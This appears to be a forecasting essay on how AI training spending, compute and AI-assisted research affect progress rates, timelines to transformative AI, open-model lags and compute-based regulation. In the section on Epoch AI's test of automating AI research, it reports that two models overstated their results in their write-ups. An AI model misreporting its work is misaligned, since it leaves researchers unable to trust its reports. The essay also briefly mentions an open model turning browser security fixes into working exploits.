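The best evidence that AI progress can outpace spending comes from METR's study of Anthropic, the most detailed look any outside group has had at a frontier developer's research. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the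 current acceleration to help from AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

The public estimate rests on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details:

| Estimate of the acceleration since October 2025 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 |
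| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Mythos was released, with the pace otherwise unchanged. The internal models don't fit that explanation. Outsiders have to take more on trust about the cause of the acceleration, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing it to AI.

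Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the study, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. If algorithms speed up but training compute doesn't, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. (With sixfold algorithmic gains and fivefold growth in training compute, the factor is 2.9.) Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
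2. Research labour is only one input to better algorithms, and experiments are the other. If both matter equally, the output of research grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to be 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. People are poor judges of their own productivity, though, and the calculation assumes that compute for experiments didn't also speed up.

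### How much of the acceleration came from compute

That assumption is probably wrong. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers suddenly have more ideas to test, it has a strong reason to buy more compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but growth in compute for experiments could still explain it.

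Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. If AI makes labour ten times as productive and the company increases its R&D compute tenfold, progress is ten times as fast. On a log scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Splitting the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives AI 44% of the whole acceleration and compute 36%.

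The split is valid only if Anthropic expanded its compute by the optimal amount under the formula. If extra compute gets steadily more expensive, the company would have bought less, and AI would deserve more of the credit. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of the argument, AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of additional compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

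Anthropic's spending allows a rough check. Its compute bill grew 2.7-fold between 2024 and 2025, and about 4.8-fold a year between mid-2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Allowing for chips that improve by 49% a year, its compute grew by about 0.61 orders of magnitude a year in the earlier period and 0.85 in the later one, which is 1.4 times as fast. If the pace of progress were simply proportional to this growth rate, it would have sped up by the same factor. Correcting for the high price of short-term contracts in the third quarter lowers the factor to about 1.3.

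Compute growth could explain between a third and a half of the increase in METR's main estimate, or nearly all of it if the true factor is 1.4. This check is crude, partly because the bill includes compute for customers, but the result is consistent with Tadepalli's view that a fast-growing research budget helped AI.

METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, which may be less relevant to a slowdown in spending than it seems. Compute for experiments isn't a bottleneck for a company that can keep buying more, but it could become one if the company's budget stopped growing.

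### Why better methods may need more compute

Experiments used most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and in one variant of their model Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training uses only a tenth of the total. Developers wouldn't spend so much on experiments if they could get the same results by thinking harder. Barlark quotes an Anthropic researcher who was "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on writing code.

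Some methods also work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) re-examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments on small models, together with published results for other innovations, could explain a gain of less than 100-fold. Much of the rest came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of compute, above all the switch from an older type of neural network to the transformer, which today's language models use. On this account, some of the apparent algorithmic progress happened because training runs got bigger. If runs stopped growing, measured efficiency would improve more slowly even if researchers kept having equally good ideas.

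It is unclear how far researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from the history of leading AI companies and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In one, labour and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. In the other, which accounts for how large frontier experiments have become, they are complements, and extra researchers soon run out of compute to test their ideas.

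The difference is large. Under Tadepalli's formula, which lies between these two cases, ten times as much research labour with no extra compute makes progress 3.5 times as fast. If labour and compute are strong complements, the extra labour might barely speed up progress. Even Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written by a supporter of the idea that AI could improve itself explosively without more hardware, calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to that idea.

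Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether AI can supply the ideas. Two models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

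This is consistent with METR's finding, which concerns AI that helps human researchers rather than replacing them. The test covered only one method, and its budget was tiny compared with a frontier company's. Still, if models can write and run experiments but rarely come up with important new methods, human ideas will limit how far AI labour can replace growth in compute.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the whole feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. Whether this keeps accelerating depends on the strengths of all the links multiplied together, so one weak link can be enough to make the process fade out. Their rough calculation suggests that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but is getting stronger. They also warn that AI could improve at research benchmarks without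 improving as much at the broader work that matters to the economy.

Parker Whitfill, the lead researcher on the time horizon forecast, is also one of the paper's nine economists. In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence overwhelming for any particular bottleneck, including limits on compute for training and experiments, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress.

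### Two cases for forecasting

Forecasters can bracket this uncertainty with two cases. In the independent case, algorithms keep improving sixfold a year (0.78 orders of magnitude) however fast spending grows. Developers would still need compute for experiments, but their current compute would be enough. In the proportional case, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

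The table below is based on Epoch AI's recent figures for training cost and price-performance, and on the assumption that compute for experiments grows as fast as compute for training. Figures are in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year.

| Growth of training cost | Growth of training compute | Effective compute, independent case | Effective compute, proportional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (3.5× a year) | 0.71 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
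| 0.20 (1.6× a year) | 0.37 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| 0 (no growth) | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

If training costs stopped rising, effective compute would grow about a third more slowly in the independent case and about three quarters more slowly in the proportional case. Both cases imply the same effective compute growth as long as spending follows its recent trend, so years of steady spending growth have done little to show which is right.

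Recent events support the view that AI progress doesn't depend on rising spending. Capabilities sped up in 2024 without a matching rise in training costs, and Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models trained using no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The best reason to expect more of this is METR's finding that AI now speeds up research substantially, since AI labour can grow far faster than a human workforce. Barnett also thinks that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow innovation dramatically.

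The case for proportional growth is that experiments take most of the R&D budget, some methods help only at large scale, and Anthropic's compute grew faster during the same year that its progress sped up. Ideas also get harder to find, so a fixed research budget should produce smaller and smaller gains unless AI offsets the added difficulty.

The truth is probably somewhere between the proportional case and full independence from compute growth. Up to 2025, the proportional case was the better default, because human research labour grew too slowly to make up for a shortage of compute. AI help with research has since made a partly independent path more plausible, but so far only at a company whose compute was also growing unusually fast. The most useful new evidence would come from a frontier developer whose R&D compute stayed flat for a year or more while its use of AI in research kept growing.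 If its models kept improving at the same pace as before, that would be strong evidence against the proportional case. It would also help if developers published how much R&D compute went into each major improvement, and if Anthropic released METR's analysis of bottlenecks.

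## Models that turn spending into a date

To predict when transformative AI will arrive, forecasters have to estimate how many orders of magnitude more effective compute it will need than today's best models. The main timeline models estimate this in different ways and make different assumptions about how much AI will speed up its own development.

### Compute required and compute affordable

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the requirement by comparing AI training with the human brain. The comparisons ranged from the computation a brain performs in one lifetime, about 10²⁴ FLOP, to all the computation in the evolution of nervous systems, about 10⁴¹. Cotra gave each a probability and compared the resulting range with what a developer could afford:

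affordable effective compute = largest training budget × operations per dollar × gain from better algorithms

The chance that transformative AI is possible by a given year is the chance that training it requires less effective compute than is affordable that year. Cotra's median was 2050, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

Spending enters the model through the training budget, which Cotra expected to double only about every two years after reaching $1 billion in 2025. If the budget grew at 0.54 OOM a year, the largest run in 2030 would cost roughly $500 billion and use about 90 times as much compute as Cotra's forecast implies. That difference is only about 2 OOM, while Cotra's comparisons span 17. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a similar structure but estimates the compute requirement differently, and it lets users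 enter their own investment path.

In Cotra's model, AI does nothing to hasten its own arrival. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Epoch AI coded and simulated, adds that feedback. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change its parameters. The model works as a loop:

1. As effective compute rises, AI can perform a larger share of tasks, including tasks in AI research and chip design.
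2. Automated work and compute for experiments add to research, which improves software and hardware.
3. More capable AI also attracts more investment, which buys more compute.

In Davidson's model, spending starts as an assumption and later becomes partly an output. His best guess was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them.

With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and that newer data moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The update changes compute and algorithms together, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from spending. GATE, Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, gives 2034 with its median settings.

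### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project estimates the requirement from trends in AI performance instead of from the brain. Its model forecasts several milestones, all narrower than transformative AI or defined differently:

- An Automated Coder could replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher could replace all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world.
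- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI would match or beat the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

The central equation describes the growth of software efficiency, the gain from better algorithms:

growth rate of software efficiency = research taste × experiment throughput ÷ (software efficiency)^β

Research taste means skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, and a shortage of either limits it. Both have diminishing returns: with the default settings, ten times as much experiment compute raises effective compute by a factor of about 4.5, and ten times as many coders working in parallel raise effective coding labour by a factor of about 3.2. The exponent β describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

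The model takes the leading company's total compute as given and divides it in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. It has no dollar figure for spending, so a forecaster who expects spending to slow has to work out how that would change the company's compute over time.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written for the project's earlier scenario, had the leading company's compute growing 3.4-fold a year through 2027. The newer model assumes slower growth in both compute and staff, which moved the forecast date for full coding automation about a year later. It also counts experiment compute as an input to research, which the earlier model left out, and this added about another year. Both changes contributed to a five-year delay between the two models' forecasts.

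Slower compute growth also matters after coding is automated. When Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, changed a setting that makes longer tasks harder to master, the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence grew from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's developers then changed a different setting to delay the Automated Coder to about the same date, and again got just over four years. The developer attributed the longer gap mainly to compute growing more slowly by then.

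### A simpler version of the same model

Kwa also wrote METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which cuts the AI Futures Model from 33 parameters to eight. Its main equation is:

growth rate of software efficiency = (human labour ÷ share of tasks not yet automated)^α × compute^ζ ÷ (software efficiency)^β

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, people concentrate on the remaining 10%, and their labour counts ten times as much. The share of tasks AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute rises, so it approaches 100% without reaching it.

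In Kwa's version, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, spending has to grow only about 1.7-fold a year to produce the 2.6-fold growth. Anthropic's compute spending has recently grown more than fourfold a year, so the model doesn't depend on today's fastest growth continuing.

The median date for 99% automation of AI research and development is 2032. Slower automation and returns that diminish faster delay that date most. Kwa found that the balance between labour and compute mattered little, because automation and compute growth both add a great deal to research.

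At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, 2.6-fold growth in compute nearly doubles research output. If compute were flat, effective labour would have to grow about 22-fold to do the same. Raising the automated share of the work from 50% to 98% would achieve that. Compute growth therefore becomes much easier to replace as AI goes from doing half the work to doing nearly all of it. But that shift takes effective compute, so slower spending delays it.

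Kwa estimates that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. The ranges for this share and for the steepness of the S-curve, which Kwa describes as educated guesses, imply that reaching 99% takes between 3 and 10 OOM of additional effective compute.

### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project used to rely only on the length of tasks that AI can complete. By August 2026, it also used developers' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The update's forecasts for an Automated Coder assumed that companies move as fast as technically feasible.

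| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 at the start of the year to mid-2028 in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It moved by about two years in total, even though the model's paths for compute and staff hadn't changed since December 2025. New evidence about AI's abilities, and new ways to interpret it, moved the date as much as a large change in spending might have.

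The forecasts shortened again in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

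| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that researchers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how automated its R&D tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

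The trend extrapolations have no separate term for spending. This matters less for a 2027 forecast than for a 2035 one, because companies have already ordered most of the compute they will use next year.

The last row is based on an unlikely part of the model's distribution. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Such a result may mean that the model's least likely simulations were right or that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model but reached no firm conclusion.

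Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that AI caused so much of the speedup. One published model implies that if Anthropic had twice its trend level of compute for experiments, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli also argues that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, as claimed, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its compute for experiments to giving up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median respondent would give up 30% of their team's compute to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to each researcher working only about 1.3 times as fast.

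Researchers may not be good at answering such hypothetical questions, and the two companies may differ. Still, a forecast that relies on AI speeding up research is weaker if a bigger research budget produced part of the gain credited to AI. Compute would then have to keep growing unusually fast for progress to continue at the new pace.

### A worked example with three spending paths

The following example shows how much spending could change the date. It assumes that price-performance improves by 0.17 OOM a year and algorithms by 0.78, while training costs grow by 0.2, 0.54 or 0.7 OOM a year (factors of 1.6, 3.5 and 5). The gaps of 4 and 10 OOM are also assumptions, not estimates. They are near the ends of the range implied by Kwa's parameters, but that range is for automating AI research, and transformative AI could need more or less.

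If algorithms improve at the same rate regardless of spending, then:

years to close the gap = gap ÷ (cost growth + 0.17 + 0.78)

In the proportional case, where algorithmic progress depends on the growth of compute, the figure of 0.78 falls to 0.41 on the slow path and rises to 0.96 on the fast path.

| Growth of training cost | 4 OOM, algorithms independent | 4 OOM, algorithms proportional | 10 OOM, algorithms independent | 10 OOM, algorithms proportional |
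|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 OOM a year | 3.5 years | 5.2 years | 8.7 years | 12.9 years |
| 0.54 OOM a year | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 6.7 years | 6.7 years |
| 0.7 OOM a year | 2.4 years | 2.2 years | 6.1 years | 5.5 years |

Slowing cost growth from 0.54 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year delays the date by less than ten months if the gap is small and algorithms improve independently of compute, but by more than six years if the gap is large and better algorithms need more compute.

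AI that speeds up research makes spending matter even less. If it doubled the rate of algorithmic progress on every path, the ten-month delay for the small gap would shrink to about four months. In the proportional case, slower spending would also reduce this speedup, because researchers would have less compute to test the ideas AI produces.

Speeding up cost growth moves the date less than slowing it down does. Raising the growth rate from 0.54 to 0.7 brings the date forward by between three months and just over a year. Starting from Grok 4's $500 million, the largest run when the small gap closes would cost about $14 billion on the middle path and $25 billion on the fast path.

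The middle and fast paths are probably unaffordable for the large gap. With independent algorithms, the largest run would cost $2.1 trillion on the middle path and nearly $9 trillion on the fast path. Spending growth would have to slow long before that unless AI had already transformed the economy.

In a more realistic path, costs grow at 0.54 for four years, to about $72 billion, and then stay flat while chips keep improving. The small gap closes before costs level off, so its date doesn't change. The large gap closes after 8.3 years if algorithmic progress is independent, and after about 15 years if it is proportional. Counting from December 2026, those dates are 2035 and 2042.

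### Whether the chance peaks before compute slows

The path with a slowdown illustrates a common argument. If limits on money, chips and power slow the growth of training compute around 2030, and transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the chance of it arriving in any given year should fall. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, argued this in 2025. He expected most progress after 2030 to come from algorithms, where the easiest gains would already be gone.

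To see how large the effect could be, suppose that transformative AI is certain to arrive within the next 15 OOM of effective compute and is equally likely at any point. The chance in a given year, if it hasn't arrived already, is the growth in effective compute that year divided by the OOM that remain. With four years of steady growth at 1.49 OOM a year, followed by flat training costs, the chances are:

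| Year | Chance of arrival that year, if it hasn't arrived before |
|---|---|
| First year of steady growth | 10% |
| Fourth year of steady growth | 14% |
| First year after costs stop rising, algorithms independent | 11% |
| First year after costs stop rising, algorithms proportional | 4% |

The chance rises during the first four years because each year without transformative AI rules out some of the smaller requirements. It then drops by almost three quarters in the proportional case, but only slightly in the independent case, where it stays above today's level. The argument for a sharp peak therefore depends on algorithmic progress slowing along with compute.

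Growth in human research staff may slow at about the same time, which strengthens the argument. Kwa assumes staff will double every year until 2029 and then grow by 10% a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expect growth in training compute and human labour to slow, not counting any help from AI.

But that help could outweigh both slowdowns. Kwa's model includes them, and its median date is still two years after compute growth starts to fall. METR doesn't give a probability for each year, but Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. By a wall, Kwa means slower growth in compute and staff around 2030 combined with no breakthroughs in architecture and no useful new ways for companies to spend their resources, so a slowdown in spending alone wouldn't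 count.

The chance could also peak later than compute growth does. Researchers need time to learn how to use a much larger stock of chips, and even with slower growth they would have far more compute than they have now. Kokotajlo suggests that if full coding automation comes late, the accumulated compute could make progress after that extremely fast. Some breakthroughs may depend more on the right idea than on another tenfold increase in compute.

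In 2025, Epoch AI expected longer building times to slow growth gradually, which would spread any peak over many years. The slowdown could also come later than 2030, because revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, revisits a March 2025 argument that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Todd had predicted that pre-training, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better software for agents would all keep improving AI through 2028. So far they have, and AI's abilities have grown faster than Todd expected. This makes AGI more likely to arrive before a slowdown, but it provides little evidence about what would happen after the slowdown if AI still fell short.

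*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. This is compatible with the earlier argument, because a forecaster can assign more probability to the years before 2030 and still think the yearly chance will fall afterwards.

### How reliable the gap is

The estimated size of the gap is the weakest part of all these models. Grok 4 used hundreds of times more compute than Cotra's lowest comparison, so the bottom of that range was too low. The remaining range of possible requirements spans more than 14 orders of magnitude. Older forecasts based on the brain could shift by decades. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

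Performance trends provide more recent evidence, but someone still has to decide what level of performance is enough. The length of tasks that AI can complete is especially hard to use. Kwa reports that a single setting in the AI Futures Model, which determines whether the trend speeds up or slows down as tasks get longer, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, far more than the one-year delay from slower compute and staff growth.

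Tests may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths implied by benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark figures were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. If task length doubles every four to seven months, a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 20 to 35 months. The delay would be longer if, as Naam finds, task lengths are also growing more slowly in real-world use than on benchmarks.

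### One scale for every ability

Effective compute treats very different improvements as interchangeable. This worked well when developers mainly made models larger and all their abilities improved together, but it works less well now that they divide compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and longer reasoning. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* itself calls the idea of training compute as a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught".

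The problem gets worse when a forecast moves from AI research to the rest of the economy. AI research has fast experiments and many tasks that a computer can score, but managing a factory or developing a medicine may require data that AI companies can only collect slowly. Tadepalli argues that METR's report therefore gives little evidence about how soon a Superhuman AI Researcher would lead to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A developer could close the gap for research and still face a different gap before transformative AI, one that more training compute doesn't directly reduce.

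If there were such a bottleneck, spending on laboratories, robots or expert training data might bring the date forward more than a larger training run would, but training cost figures would not include that spending. The models would then underestimate the effect of total spending and overestimate the effect of spending on compute.

### Revenue as a source of compute

A date calculated from a fixed spending path also ignores the effect of AI progress on spending. The AI Futures Model predicts revenue from capability, but only to help estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that the leading developer's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the model, the extra revenue doesn't buy more compute, because the compute path is fixed in advance. Kwa's version has the same limitation, whereas Davidson's model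 and GATE let AI's effects change investment.

The worked example shows what this feedback could do. On the middle path, training costs grow by 0.54 OOM while effective compute grows by 1.49, a ratio of 0.36. Suppose that costs grow because better models earn more, and that this ratio stays the same. Then:

growth of effective compute = (price-performance growth + algorithmic growth) ÷ (1 – 0.36)

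If algorithmic progress halved to 0.39 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, closing a 4 OOM gap would take 3.6 years with spending on its fixed path. With feedback from model capability to spending, it would take 4.6 years, because weaker models would bring in less money for training. If algorithmic progress doubled instead, the feedback would shorten the time from 1.8 years to 1.5.

Construction times and long contracts delay the effect of revenue on compute, so the feedback could barely change a forecast for 2027 and still substantially change one for the mid-2030s.

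## What the cost path means before transformative AI arrives

Even if two cost paths lead to transformative AI at about the same date, the years before it can be very different. The growth of training costs affects who can build frontier models, which models regulators cover, how much the economy depends on AI investment, and how many chips are left to serve customers. This section compares the three paths from the earlier worked example, in which the cost of the largest training run grows 1.6-fold a year (falling growth), 3.5-fold (steady) or 5-fold (rising).

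### Who can compete

In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Scharre (2024) expected rising costs to push frontier research towards an oligopoly. If costs kept doubling about every ten months, a frontier run would cost $650 million in 2025, $1.5 billion in 2026 and about $50 billion in 2030. The 2030 cost would test the limits of what large companies can spend, which Scharre put in the tens of billions of dollars a year. In a second projection, the doubling time lengthens by 1.5 months each year, so a run costs only $4.3 billion in 2030 and private companies can afford frontier runs until at least the mid-2030s. Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025, close to the first projection, but no publicly known run has reached the $1.5 billion projected for 2026.

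Scharre also calculated how quickly others could catch up. With chips and algorithms improving at the rates of the time, matching a $1.5 billion model from 2026 would cost $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031. These two trends together determine how far behind a poorer developer is. If it uses the same methods as the leader but spends only 1/*k* as much, then:

lag in years = log₁₀ *k* ÷ (cost growth + price-performance growth + algorithmic growth)

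At the recent rates of 0.54, 0.17 and 0.78 OOM a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is eight months behind. If its budget stays flat while the leader's grows, *k* rises and the lag lengthens by about four months every year, compared with two months on the falling path and five on the rising one. Faster cost growth should therefore reduce the number of developers competing at the frontier, though by less than one would expect from the dollar figures.

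The best evidence on lags comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a public closed model first scored as high on one index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at its release in July 2024. Since then, the cost of the most expensive known training run has risen tenfold, but the best open-weight models have stayed within a few months of closed ones.

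Other measures give longer lags:

- Epoch AI found an average of four months on its capabilities index between January and May 2026.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the lag for hacking and related skills.
- *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, found 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones.

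Open models' differing results on public and private tests suggest that developers tune them to the tests they can see. Estimates of how quickly open models caught up in the past depend just as much on the choice of test. Scharre reported that an open equivalent of GPT-3.5 appeared within seven months, but on four benchmarks compiled by the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models didn't catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024.

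Under the lag formula, a developer three months behind the leader would spend about 40% as much. Moonshot probably spends much less. The newsletter Interconnects describes it as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI on "far, far fewer resources". So followers must have other advantages, such as learning from the leaders' published ideas or training on their models' outputs. Raschka points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be wider.

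Scharre's projection was too pessimistic about developers in countries cut off from advanced chips. It placed them two to three years behind the frontier, assuming that US export controls worked perfectly and that these developers had no chips newer than those of 2020. Scharre noted that, in practice, Chinese companies could smuggle chips or rent them abroad.

Staying close to the frontier is becoming expensive for open developers too. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with 1 trillion for its predecessors. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for it, up from $4. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per test task, almost as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04, while the weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04.

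Even so, high training costs don't confine dangerous abilities to a few organizations for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### Regulation by training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California's frontier AI law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. That total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

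If spending keeps growing, fixed compute thresholds will cover many more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, up from about 30 in April 2025, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, up from two. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

Their forecast works in three steps:

1. Compute for all AI work grows about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and Kumar and Manning call the weights subjective.
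2. Training of released models takes 40% of that compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. The training compute is divided among models of different sizes in the same pattern as between 2017 and 2023. A group of models ten times as large gets roughly ten times as much compute in total.

The last step means each tenfold range of model sizes contains about the same number of models. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run. The number of new models above a fixed threshold each year is therefore roughly 15 times the number of orders of magnitude between the threshold and the largest run. With Grok 4 as the largest run, that gives about 10 new models a year above 10²⁶ FLOP. Three years later, it would be 27 a year on the falling path, 42 on the steady path and 50 on the rising path.

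Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) shows a wider range, using three scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | Largest training cluster | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run, per year | Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | 528 |

Spending explains only part of the difference, because the scenarios also differ in how many companies train large models. Both studies use a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones.

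Both forecasts could also be too high if leading developers need less compute than expected. Epoch AI's median scenario had about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed at or below that level, including some that advanced the frontier. California's threshold would not cover these models, even though Anthropic's compute figure includes reinforcement learning. The law also defines a class of "frontier developers", so it would still cover Anthropic if the company had trained a single larger model. The California Department of Technology, which recommends updates to the definitions, lists another category for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue-based rule still works when a company's models become cheaper to train.

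Better algorithms make the problem worse every year. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 15 months, which is below even the EU threshold. This also affects international agreements that would monitor large clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. A 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 32,000 H100 chips for three months. After one year of sixfold progress, the same result would take about 5,300 chips, and after two years about 900, which would be much easier to hide.

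Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. Nesov suggests that Claude Fable 5 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods developed since then might cut this to a third. In that case, a covert developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. These are guesses, but they show why the average Claude model is a poor guide to where to set a limit.

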